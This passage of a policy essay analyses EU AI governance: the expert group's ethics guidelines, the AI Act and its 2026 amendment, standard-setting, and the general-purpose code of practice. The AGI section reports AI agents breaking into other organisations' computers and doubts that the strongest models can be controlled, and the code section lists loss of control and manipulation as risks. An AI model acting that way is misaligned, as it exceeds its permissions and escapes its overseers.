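Still, an absolute principle is a much weaker constraint than a ban on a particular use. Under the guidelines, a police chief who wants face recognition in every railway station would be the one to judge whether it respects human dignity, and could sincerely conclude that it does. A rule against face recognition in stations would take that decision away from the chief.

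### Artificial general intelligence and other distant risks

Metzinger was also unhappy about what happened to the passage on long-term risks. In the December draft, the experts discussed AI that might become conscious and suffer, AI that acted on its own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improved itself without supervision. They considered these possibilities very unlikely for the time being but potentially very harmful, and recommended research to reduce the uncertainty. In a footnote, they warned that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built those values in.

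The final guidelines keep a short passage on long-term concerns, but the specific examples moved to a footnote, along with a note that many of the experts considered them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta overstate the change when they report that the original section disappeared completely, except for a hint in the footnote.

Industry does not seem to have been mainly responsible for this change. Two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Loi and AlgorithmWatch, who otherwise worried about business influence, also objected that including hypothetical harms without scientific evidence would make the document less respectable. Smuha recalls that the group argued about AGI until the last hour of its last meeting, and that members' opinions often did not depend on whether they were from companies,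 universities or campaign groups.

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final guidelines. The day after their release, he wrote that he shared Metzinger's disappointment. The members who called these risks unrealistic now look overconfident. No AI is known to be conscious, but AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers, and employees of leading AI companies have doubted whether anyone can control the companies' strongest models.

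Experts are the right people to estimate how likely a disaster is, but how much a society should spend on preventing a very unlikely one is partly a question of values. Academics who threaten to resign have no more authority to settle that question than companies do. The footnote at least showed readers that the experts disagreed, which gave a parliament something to investigate.

### Was it "ethics washing"?

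Metzinger accused companies, and sometimes governments, of "ethics washing", which he defined in his slides as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. Besides the guidelines, he had in mind projects such as the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich, which Facebook financed. The accusation is about motive, so weak guidelines alone do not prove it.

Klöver and Fanta report that in November 2018 the expert group broke off its discussion of laws, which was part of its second task, because it feared it would not finish the guidelines on time. The delay suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws.

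Metzinger also had a point about the commercial purpose. He described the ethics debate as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy" in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The experts wrote openly in the draft that ethics could help develop "a unique brand of AI", and that trust would lead more people to use it. But a commercial motive for ethics is different from a plan to prevent laws, and a company might welcome strict rules if they persuaded customers to buy its products.

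Both versions of the guidelines, however, state that they do not replace regulation and are not meant to deter it. Some commenters thought the draft blurred the difference between ethics and law, so the group set up a small legal team to review the text. As a result, the final version lists lawfulness separately.

A disclaimer is easy to write, so the experts' later actions are better evidence. On 26 June 2019, eleven weeks after the guidelines came out, the same group published its recommendations to governments. It asked them to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" and to consider making traceability, audits and advance oversight compulsory for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting these recommendations. If industry had hoped the experts would persuade the EU not to legislate, that hope had failed by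 that summer.

Later delays had other causes. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised to propose legislation within 100 days of taking office, but the Commission published only the White Paper in that time and did not propose the AI Act until April 2021. The guidelines may have delayed legislation by a few months, but nobody can show that a law would have come sooner without them. Although some companies plausibly wanted "ethics washing", the term does not describe what happened well.

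### Companies that answer to themselves

A company that adopts the guidelines decides for itself whether its AI meets the seven requirements. Suppose the supermarket chain has to decide whether fairness in its CV tool means equal chances for qualified applicants or equal numbers of men and women. As the guidelines recommend, it consults some applicants and writes down its reasons for choosing equal chances. A rejected applicant then writes to say that the choice was wrong.

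The guidelines encourage the supermarket to explain itself and to offer redress if it has harmed the applicant, but they give the applicant no right to either. Unless the supermarket has broken a law, such as one against discrimination, nobody outside the company can overrule it, so it can reply to the applicant without changing anything. The guidelines therefore leave out the part of accountability in which somebody else judges the company and can impose consequences.

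The digital rights group Access Now, which was represented among the experts, acknowledged that voluntary guidelines have this problem. Its *Algorithmic accountability* welcomed the decision to base the principles on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which connects them to existing legal rights. But this does not help much with the supermarket's choice, since both definitions of fairness are defensible readings of a right to equal treatment.

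Loi had seen this difficulty in the draft. No system can satisfy every definition of fairness, so "getting rid of bias" is not a sensible goal, and somebody has to choose which kinds of bias to accept. He thought these choices should have public legitimacy where possible. He asked the experts for a procedure for weighing principles when people disagree, and for advice on how public institutions could help with the hardest questions.

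In the final guidelines, the experts called for "accountable deliberation" about such conflicts. They did not say who should organise it, who should take part or whether a company would have to accept the result. Until somebody settles those questions, the decision stays with the practitioner. A conscientious firm might invite applicants and unions to a meeting, but a firm that only held a discussion among its own managers could also call that deliberation.

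Metzinger wanted to move the debate to universities. In his slides, he proposed spending 12.5% of the investment on a European ethics hub and a network to spread its research. This would make the debate less dependent on companies and help with the shortage of trained ethicists. But voters cannot remove professors either. Metzinger seems to have recognised that research could not settle the matter, because he also demanded binding rules with "the legitimacy of a full democratic process".

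### The right to opt out

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's draft guidelines gave people more say in some respects than the final version. The draft gave consumers and users the right to decide whether AI should make decisions about them, to opt out and to withdraw later. Governments were to tell citizens about any automated use of their data and offer them an opt-out. A footnote also mentioned a right "to individually and collectively decide on how AI systems operate" at work.

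That footnote is the closest the experts came to democratic control. Warehouse workers with such a right could have decided together whether software should set the pace of their work, or at least which data it could use. In the final guidelines, the experts recommend informing and consulting workers, which allows an employer to install the software even if workers object.

Individual opt-outs are less powerful than they sound. Loi asked who should bear the consequences when somebody refuses to be scored. A person who opts out of credit scoring may be unable to borrow money, and a driver cannot reasonably opt out of the driving test. Some people should not be able to opt out, such as a tax evader whom a fraud detector would catch.

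An opt-out from the CV tool would help applicants only if the supermarket had a recruiter read their CVs with equal care. If those CVs went to the bottom of the pile, nearly everyone would accept the software, and the supermarket could cite their consent as proof that they were happy with it. Even a well-run opt-out would leave the tool in place for everyone else, so applicants who thought that no employer should rank people by software could not stop the practice by opting out.

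Whether to have a system like the CV tool at all is a collective decision, but neither version of the guidelines provides for the public to make it. Under one part of one requirement, practitioners should consider how a system affects democracy, for example through its use in elections. The CV tool has nothing to do with elections, so it could easily pass that part of the assessment without anyone ever having voted for it.

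### Faults, and limits that come with advice

Some of these shortcomings come from the kind of document the experts were asked to write. Smuha calls criticism of the guidelines for being non-binding "misplaced or, at the very least, wrongly addressed", because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and an expert group cannot make law. She is right. Letting 52 unelected people impose duties on every company in Europe would have been less democratic. The guidelines rely on self-assessment and create no enforceable rights for the same reason. People who think the EU should have begun with a law are criticising the Commission, which the European Parliament can question and, with a large enough majority, dismiss.

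Smuha also objects to judging the guidelines in isolation. EU laws already applied to AI in 2019, and the experts' recommendations for new ones were due within months. As the group's former coordinator, Smuha had an interest in defending it, but events have supported her description of the guidelines as one step towards law. The AI Act now bans social scoring and restricts police use of live face recognition, so elected politicians eventually set some of the limits that the experts had not. The Act sets no limits on autonomous weapons because it does not cover military AI.

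Metzinger wrote in April 2019 that, realistically, only the next European Commission could develop convincing red lines. Although he criticized the guidelines, he called them a compromise that was "nevertheless the best in the world on the subject" and thought them much better than anything in China or the United States.

The lack of red lines is still a fault in the EU guidelines, even though they are not binding. UNESCO's recommendation is also voluntary, yet it rules out social scoring and mass surveillance. A list of prohibited uses would have given members of parliament and campaigners a definite proposal to support or attack two years before the Commission produced one, even though the list alone would not have stopped anyone.

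The experts could also have been more open about their disagreements. A note on the first page says that not every member agrees with every statement, but the guidelines do not record who wanted which changes or why. The dispute over red lines became public because members told journalists about it. If the experts had published the arguments for and against each proposed ban, readers could have judged whether industry had a good case.

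The Commission is to blame for the group's make-up. It had good reason to invite companies, since they know how developers work and guidelines that no engineer could follow would have been useless, but that does not justify giving business half the seats. The group had few members to speak for the benefit claimants, patients and job applicants who have to live with the results of AI.

The experts could have given practitioners simple advice that needed no new democratic institutions, such as not to introduce AI that monitors or ranks employees until the employees' elected representatives have agreed to it. Employers could have ignored this advice, like everything else in the guidelines, but any that followed it would have given their workers a veto. It would be unfair to expect the experts to have designed new institutions, since they had nine months, met in person nine times and were supposed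 to produce a second report. Loi mentions complaints that they had to work in 14 parallel groups without enough time to deliberate.

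## The AI Act: trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The European Parliament and the Council had the authority that the expert group lacked, and with the AI Act they turned trustworthy AI from advice into law. They sorted AI by the risk it poses rather than simply making the seven requirements compulsory. They banned some uses as unacceptable and let companies sell other risky systems once somebody has judged the remaining risk to be acceptable.

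### What the Act bans, restricts and leaves alone

The strictest rules are the bans in Article 5. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an online guide, counts ten of them. Eight have applied since February 2025 and two since 2 December 2026. In outline, nobody may use AI (or, in most cases, sell it) to:

- manipulate or deceive people into decisions that cause significant harm
- exploit people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm
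- score people on their behaviour or personality, if this leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting
- predict that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits
- build face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- infer people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
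- infer race, political opinions, religion, trade-union membership or sexual orientation from biometric data such as a face
- identify people in public places in real time for the police, with exceptions such as finding a kidnapping victim or stopping a terrorist attack
- make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent
- make child sexual abuse material

Some of these go well beyond the guidelines, but the ban on social scoring is conditional. A government may still rate citizens if the consequences are justified, proportionate and related to the behaviour it rated. That keeps some of the weighing Metzinger objected to, although a regulator or a court can now overrule the government's view of what is justified.

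A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates and that needs an outside check, such as a medical device or a lift. It can also be high-risk because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The supermarket's CV tool falls under employment.

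A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk despite having a listed use, for instance because it only sorts documents by type. The provider must then record its reasons and register the system. This exception excludes systems that profile people, so it would not cover the CV tool. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

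For some other systems, the Act imposes only transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose that it is artificial. For most AI, such as spam filters, the only duty is to support the AI literacy of staff.

General-purpose models have their own chapter because a model with thousands of possible uses cannot be classified by use. Their developers must document how they built and tested a model, give information to firms that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

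### What became of the seven requirements

The preamble of an EU law consists of numbered recitals, which explain the law but create no duties themselves. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*, the seven requirements appear as "non-binding ethical principles". Lawmakers did make much of their content binding in the articles that follow, mostly for high-risk systems:

| Requirement in the guidelines | Binding for high-risk systems | Voluntary or missing |
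|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A design that lets people oversee the system; trained staff to do it | Asking the people affected whether to use it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality of training and test data, alongside existing privacy law | |
| Transparency | Logs, instructions for deployers, notice to people the system helps to judge | |
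| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias; accessibility | Stakeholder participation; diverse development teams |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Very little | Environmental sustainability |
| Accountability | Risk management, documentation and a conformity assessment | Independent checks for most listed uses |

Lawmakers left the rest to voluntary codes of conduct. Article 95 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers elements of the ethics guidelines and environmental sustainability. The related recital (reproduced on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman) encourages but does not require companies to involve trade unions, consumer groups and others in designing AI.

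The Commission must also ask standards bodies for ways to reduce the energy that high-risk systems use, and developers of general-purpose models must document how much energy their models consume. SDIA, an advocacy group, calls the checklist of company duties "meager".

Article 1 of the Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), does mention democracy, alongside the rule of law and environmental protection. But Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, find that the provisions mainly concern health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify only risks to these three. Fundamental rights arguably include the right to vote, and systems meant to influence elections are on the high-risk list. But the maker of a CV tool has no reason under these rules to ask whether employers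 should have so much power over applicants.

### Who judges a risk acceptable

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must look for reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and control or explain the rest. The provider must continue until the remaining risk, called the residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*).

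The article does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. Since risk management is the provider's duty, the provider usually decides, and an authority may question the decision later. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* criticised the Commission's 2021 draft of this rule as unworkable and recommended a test of reasonableness, more guidance from regulators and more stakeholder involvement. Lawmakers limited the risks that providers must look for to those that are reasonably foreseeable, but they did not require providers to consult the people who would face those risks.

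Three researchers at the University of Oxford saw a deeper problem in the same draft. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU conflated two ideas:

1. Under the Act, a high-risk system counts as trustworthy once its risks are acceptable.
2. Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement, and developers or other experts usually make it.
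3. Trust depends on more than risk. It also depends, for example, on the institution that uses the system and on whether people can hold it to account.
4. So a system can pass the test and still not be trusted, and people can trust a system that does not deserve it.

For the first step, they point to the draft's wording. It prohibited AI whose risks were "unacceptable", allowed high-risk AI whose residual risks were "acceptable", and presented the assessment before sale as the way to ensure trustworthiness. The idea of acceptability was missing from the Commission's 2020 White Paper but had appeared in the experts' guidelines, which referred to "unacceptable harm" and ethically acceptable trade-offs.

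The second step is part of an old dispute about regulating risk. Some scholars want experts to decide because lay people and politicians are bad at weighing costs and benefits. Others reply that knowing more about a danger does not entitle anyone to a larger say in whether others should face it. Laux and colleagues find that the Act mostly follows the first view, whereas some of the guidelines' requirements, such as transparency, were meant to let ordinary people take part.

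Research on other technologies supports the third step. People who trust the institutions managing a risk tend to find the risk more acceptable, but it is unclear which causes which. If trust comes first, the AI Act needs the public's trust before it can create any. If people instead judge a technology first and trust its regulators accordingly, trust depends on how AI turns out in practice.

The fourth step is awkward for governments that want to increase trust, because trust could rise, or outrage fall, without the system becoming more trustworthy. An agency might reassure people by putting an official in charge of a system, even if the official has almost no effect on its decisions. People may also object less to discrimination when an algorithm is responsible.

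Laux and colleagues' argument is more persuasive about who judges trustworthiness than about when. They criticise the EU for sharply dividing trustworthy from untrustworthy systems before sale, when trustworthiness is something institutions have to keep earning. But Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life and to learn from data gathered after its release. This makes the division less sharp, though the provider still decides where it lies.

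The final law also addresses some of their criticism. Public bodies and certain private deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and people affected have some rights to complain. But the supermarket would not normally have to make such an assessment for its CV tool. Lawmakers kept the standard of acceptability but narrowed Article 9, which now covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

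### What research says about trust in public-sector AI

To find out whether the law could create well-placed trust, Laux and colleagues searched two research databases in April 2022 for work on trust in AI in the public sector. They found 541 papers and kept 71, of which 38 were mainly normative and 33 mainly empirical. They then looked closely at the 13 normative and 9 empirical papers that dealt with citizens' trust, involved public institutions and treated trust as something to explain.

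The normative papers mostly favoured public accountability and participation, which are hard to reconcile with letting experts decide which risks are acceptable. Their remedies included independent tribunals, rights to challenge decisions, and testing that involves affected people. Several authors also recognised that citizens would struggle to assess a technical system. Citizens could instead judge the experts' behaviour, for example whether they accept outside review.

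The empirical results were mixed:

- Kennedy and colleagues found that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human expert's when forecasting world events or reoffending. They still preferred a trained person to be involved.
- Yalcin and colleagues found that Americans trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, and were less willing to take a case to a court that used an algorithm.
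- Aoki found that people in Japan trusted government chatbots less for questions about parenting than for questions about sorting rubbish. In another study, more people trusted an AI-assisted nursing plan when they knew that a human was still involved in the decision.
- Wang and colleagues surveyed people in China who had just used a tax robot called "Tax Baby", and found no significant link between using it and trusting the government.

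A law that covers every sector cannot easily account for differences in how people see particular uses of AI. The Japanese public saw chatbots for parents and chatbots for waste collection very differently, but both would have fallen outside the draft AI Act's high-risk list.

None of the empirical studies had participants from the EU, and their results may not apply in other places or periods. None of the reviewed studies looked closely at whether asking for consent increases trust. The review therefore cannot show that the AI Act will fail to create trust in Europe, but it does show that the Commission had little evidence that the Act would succeed.

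Even good evidence about trust would not settle which risks are acceptable. Kennedy and colleagues found that people were more troubled by software that failed to predict a crime than by software that wrongly predicted one. Many criminal courts, by contrast, would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. A system designed to match the survey might therefore be popular but unjust.

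### Twenty thousand honest people

A hypothetical tool helps a benefits agency decide whose payments to suspend while officials check for fraud. It screens one million honest claimants and wrongly flags 2% of them, or 20,000 people. It also screens 10,000 fraudsters and catches 8,000. The provider could truthfully advertise that the tool is right about nearly 98% of the people it screens, even though 71% of the 28,000 people it flags are honest.

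The provider can make the tool more cautious, at a price:

| Honest claimants flagged | Number of honest people | Fraudsters caught | Fraudsters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |

Lowering the false alarm rate from 2% to 1% spares five honest people for every extra fraudster who gets away. Under Article 9, the provider must test the tool against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so it has to choose a limit beforehand. A technical standard can usefully require the provider to measure the false alarm rate, use a large enough sample and report the result for different groups. If 100,000 of the honest claimants were born abroad and the tool wrongly flagged 8,000 of them, their rate would be 8%, compared with 1.3% for everyone else, and the 2% average would not show the difference.

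Whether 20,000 mistakes are too many depends partly on what happens to the people affected, and no measurement can settle it. If the agency sends them a letter asking for a payslip, many people might accept the figure. If it stops their rent money for two months, even 5,000 might be intolerable. The provider controls how often the tool is wrong, but the agency and the legislature decide how much harm each mistake causes. As in the Dutch benefits scandal, making the software more accurate would not change the rule that causes the harm.

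Defenders of the tool would want to compare it with the officials it replaces. If the officials had wrongly suspended 3% of honest claimants, the tool would reduce the number of people wrongly suspended by 10,000 a year, and rejecting it on grounds of risk would be hard to justify. But claimants might prefer a system in which nobody loses a payment before an official has heard their side, which a parliament can offer them and the provider cannot.

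### Did the legislature already decide?

Supporters of the Act can reply that elected politicians made the most important value judgements themselves. Politicians decided that police may not predict crimes from personality alone, that employers may use software to rank applicants, and that employers and benefits agencies must meet stricter rules than the owner of a spam filter. On this view, engineers only carry out political decisions.

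The reply is right about the lists, and no voluntary guideline could have achieved as much. Parliament and the Council also keep some control over later changes. The Commission can add high-risk uses within the areas in Annex III, but either Parliament or the Council can block an addition, and a new prohibition needs a new law.

But when lawmakers put benefits tools on the high-risk list, they allowed them on certain conditions and set no maximum error rate, so nobody voted to accept 2%. Legislatures can set numerical limits, as the EU has done for air pollutants. They could hardly choose one error rate for all AI, since errors in a cancer test and a benefits check do different kinds of harm, but they could set limits for particular uses, or require a public body to set them after hearing from the people affected.

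National parliaments have limited room to fill the gap. According to the Act's first recital, member states may not restrict the development, sale or use of AI unless the Act allows it. They can pass laws that protect workers better, and a government can decline to buy a tool for its own agencies. But a general limit on false alarms in all private companies' software could conflict with EU law.

### The 2026 amendment

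The Digital Omnibus tested how much control the legislature had. Accounts of the amendment give different adoption dates because it passed through several stages. The Council completed the votes on 29 June, and the presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the text on 8 July, which is the date given in the Official Journal version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

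The main change delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers cited the late standards and delays in setting up the national authorities that were supposed to supervise companies. They concluded that keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive than they had expected.

The Commission had proposed that the rules start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the Council both rejected this and chose fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. This supports the view that elected politicians were in charge, since they refused to let an unelected institution decide when people's protection would begin.

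Lawmakers also bargained over which products the Act should cover. Parliament wanted changes that would have largely exempted medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery from the high-risk rules. In an April negotiating note, the Council of the European Union (2026) reported "no support" among the governments for such a radical change. Lawmakers eventually moved only machinery out of the main regime, and told the Commission to write equivalent safety requirements into the law on machines by August 2028.

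The two new prohibitions show that lawmakers can still draw red lines after a technology has spread. The prohibitions respond to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. They cover both systems made for this purpose and general image generators that foreseeably produce such pictures and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Somebody therefore still has to decide how much prevention is enough, which would be hard to avoid without banning image generators altogether. But this judgement is narrower than the one in Article 9, because lawmakers have already decided that the pictures themselves are unacceptable.

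Lawmakers also partly settled the conflict between privacy and fairness that the guidelines had left to each firm. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as information about disability, when this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to AI that is not high-risk. The firm must show that anonymous or artificial data would not work, and it must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. Both the supermarket and the maker of its CV tool can therefore check how disabled applicants fare, if enough of them are willing to disclose their disability.

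Critics attacked the amendment from opposite directions. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected that lawmakers had weakened the Act before testing it. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) described the amendment as deregulation disguised as a technical exercise, and complained that the Commission relied heavily on "reality check" talks with industry. EDRi would have preferred more guidance and money for enforcement, and thought lawmakers had added the new bans too hastily.

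Raposo is right that the amendment keeps most requirements for high-risk systems. But the delay is more than cosmetic for the people those requirements should protect, particularly because of an exemption for older products. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The original Act contained the same exemption with a cut-off in August 2026, so by moving the date, lawmakers extended it to products that enter the market in the following sixteen months.

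A firm that launches its CV tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it leaves the design essentially unchanged. According to the amendment's recitals, this applies to new copies of the tool as well as those already sold. An applicant the tool rejects in 2029 might have none of the protection Parliament voted for in 2024.

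## Who fills in the AI Act's requirements, and who can complain

When the high-risk rules do apply to a CV tool, its provider will find many of them vague. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, is typical. It requires the provider to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively, using measures that suit its risks and setting. Those people must be able to understand the tool's limits, avoid relying on it too much, overrule it and stop it. But Article 14 does not settle whether reviewing 500 rejections in an afternoon counts as oversight, or whether a recruiter should read each CV before seeing its score.

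Lawmakers left most such questions to private standards bodies rather than answering them directly or giving them to a public agency. For general-purpose models, the Commission had outside experts write a code of practice.

### From the Act to a drafting committee

The EU has relied on harmonised standards in this way since 1985. National government representatives vote on the Commission's request for a standard, but the European Parliament does not. In May 2023 the Commission requested AI standards on ten subjects, including human oversight, from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR.

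CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its experts write drafts in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers and try to reach a consensus. Outsiders can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry. The national bodies then vote, after agreeing their positions with their members. Those members pay a membership fee, and experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels.

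Some participants in JTC 21's work have no vote. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials follow the work. They advise on the law but do not help with drafting. Four organisations representing consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms may also take part without a vote. The EU pays the consumer body ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000 for all their work on standards, not only AI. The four organisations still have some influence, since the one for small firms runs the working group on risk management.

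CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, in *Bias baked in* (2025), identified 143 people who said they belonged to it, mostly from LinkedIn, and examined the membership of several national committees:

| Committee | Business | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 identified members) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
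| France's national committee | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| Britain's national committee (89 members) | More than half | One in five | 2 members |

The Commission disputes that industry dominates. It told the Ombudsman that, according to a questionnaire launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. Neither count is very reliable. Corporate Europe Observatory missed members who do not mention the committee online, and the Commission put the total membership at more than 200. The questionnaire results are on a platform outsiders cannot access, and the Commission has no official figures. In January 2025 it had acknowledged that industry was still in the majority.

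The number of seats also does not fully reflect a company's influence, because a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had heard people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. They must present the position their national body has agreed, so Microsoft does not get three votes, but leading the delegations helps it shape the discussion.

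Companies and officials have already clashed over the meaning of "risk". According to an expert who took part, large American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard for quality management, ISO/IEC 42001. In that standard, risk means risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own lost profits. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. Its officials had no vote in the committee, but the Commission ultimately decides which standards bring legal benefits. The argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

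### One finished standard

According to the European Parliament's research service, CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. That October, their boards told JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the end of 2026 as the new target. A small group can work faster, but a trade union that can spare only one expert for one day a week will find it harder to influence the text.

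CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), did not go to the national bodies for comment until May 2026. By October only one harmonised standard existed, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. ANEC had contributed from the beginning, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes.

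EN 18286 will change rather little for job applicants, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything." The maker of the CV tool can use the standard to organise its records and to decide who must approve a new version. If it does, regulators will presume that its quality management complies with Article 17 of the Act. That presumption does not cover human oversight, because JTC 21 was still working on the standard for human oversight in October. For now, the firm has to decide for itself how many rejections a recruiter can sensibly review.

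The European Parliament cannot amend a standard. Once the Commission has cited one, Parliament or a national government can formally object that it does not satisfy the law. The Commission, which approved the standard, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If a standard is too weak, the Commission can also write its own "common specifications" under Article 41. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

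### Reading the standards

Courts have had more effect than Parliament, at least on public access to standards. Standards bodies sell their standards, and for years people generally had to buy one to read it. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused. On 5 March 2024, the EU Court of Justice ruled in their favour (case C-588/21 P), holding that harmonised standards "form part of EU law" and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. An online shop still sells EN 18286, but anyone can now ask the Commission for access to it.

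The ruling covered finished standards. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* points out that the Court did not decide whether the public may also see the agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that these documents are not law and that releasing them would damage CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest and would therefore exclude every company that makes AI.

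Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, about this secrecy. Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). But she also called for more openness from the standards bodies, as her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Commission does not have to comply. Citizens can therefore read JTC 21's final rule on human oversight, but may never learn which companies argued for a weaker one.

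### The provider's own assessment

The maker of the CV tool must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it, whether or not the firm follows a standard. Article 43 lets providers do this themselves, without an outside assessor, for most of the uses in Annex III, including hiring. The firm checks its management system, documents and design against the Act, then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and registers the tool in an EU database. For biometric systems such as face recognition, a provider needs an outside assessor unless it has fully applied harmonised standards.

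National market surveillance authorities can check the tool after it goes on sale. The presumption of compliance does not stop them from finding a fault, but it gives a firm that followed the standard a stronger position in any dispute. That advantage matters because standards often prescribe steps rather than results, so a firm could carry out every prescribed check for bias and still sell a biased tool. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that prescribing steps tends to make it harder to enforce an outcome.

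### The code of practice for general-purpose models

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of these models to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others contributed. Neither Parliament nor the public voted on the text.

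AI developers held separate workshops with the drafters, which gave them better access than other participants had. In a report summarised in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl concluded that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages". But the companies did not get everything they wanted, since Meta refused to sign the final text.

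The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. They must look for at least four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Each developer chooses how much risk it will accept but must set measurable limits in advance, which should make them harder to relax just before a release. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones or can show that the model is about as safe as another that already complies.

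Developers send their safety reports to the Commission's AI Office. This is an advantage over the White House accord, under which reports go only to a company's own board. The public learns much less, because developers have to publish summaries only when a model may be riskier than comparable ones on the EU market, and only as far as publishing them helps to reduce the risk.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have signed the code of practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the main Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act and reduces its paperwork. The Parliament's research service stresses that signing does not bring the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. Meta, which has not signed, still has to obey the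 Act but must find its own way to show that it does.

### Expertise and speed

The Commission defends its reliance on standards bodies by pointing out that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation, who has long taken part in standard-setting, agrees that laws would become even more complex if they contained every technical detail. A parliament would also struggle to update them whenever the technology changed.

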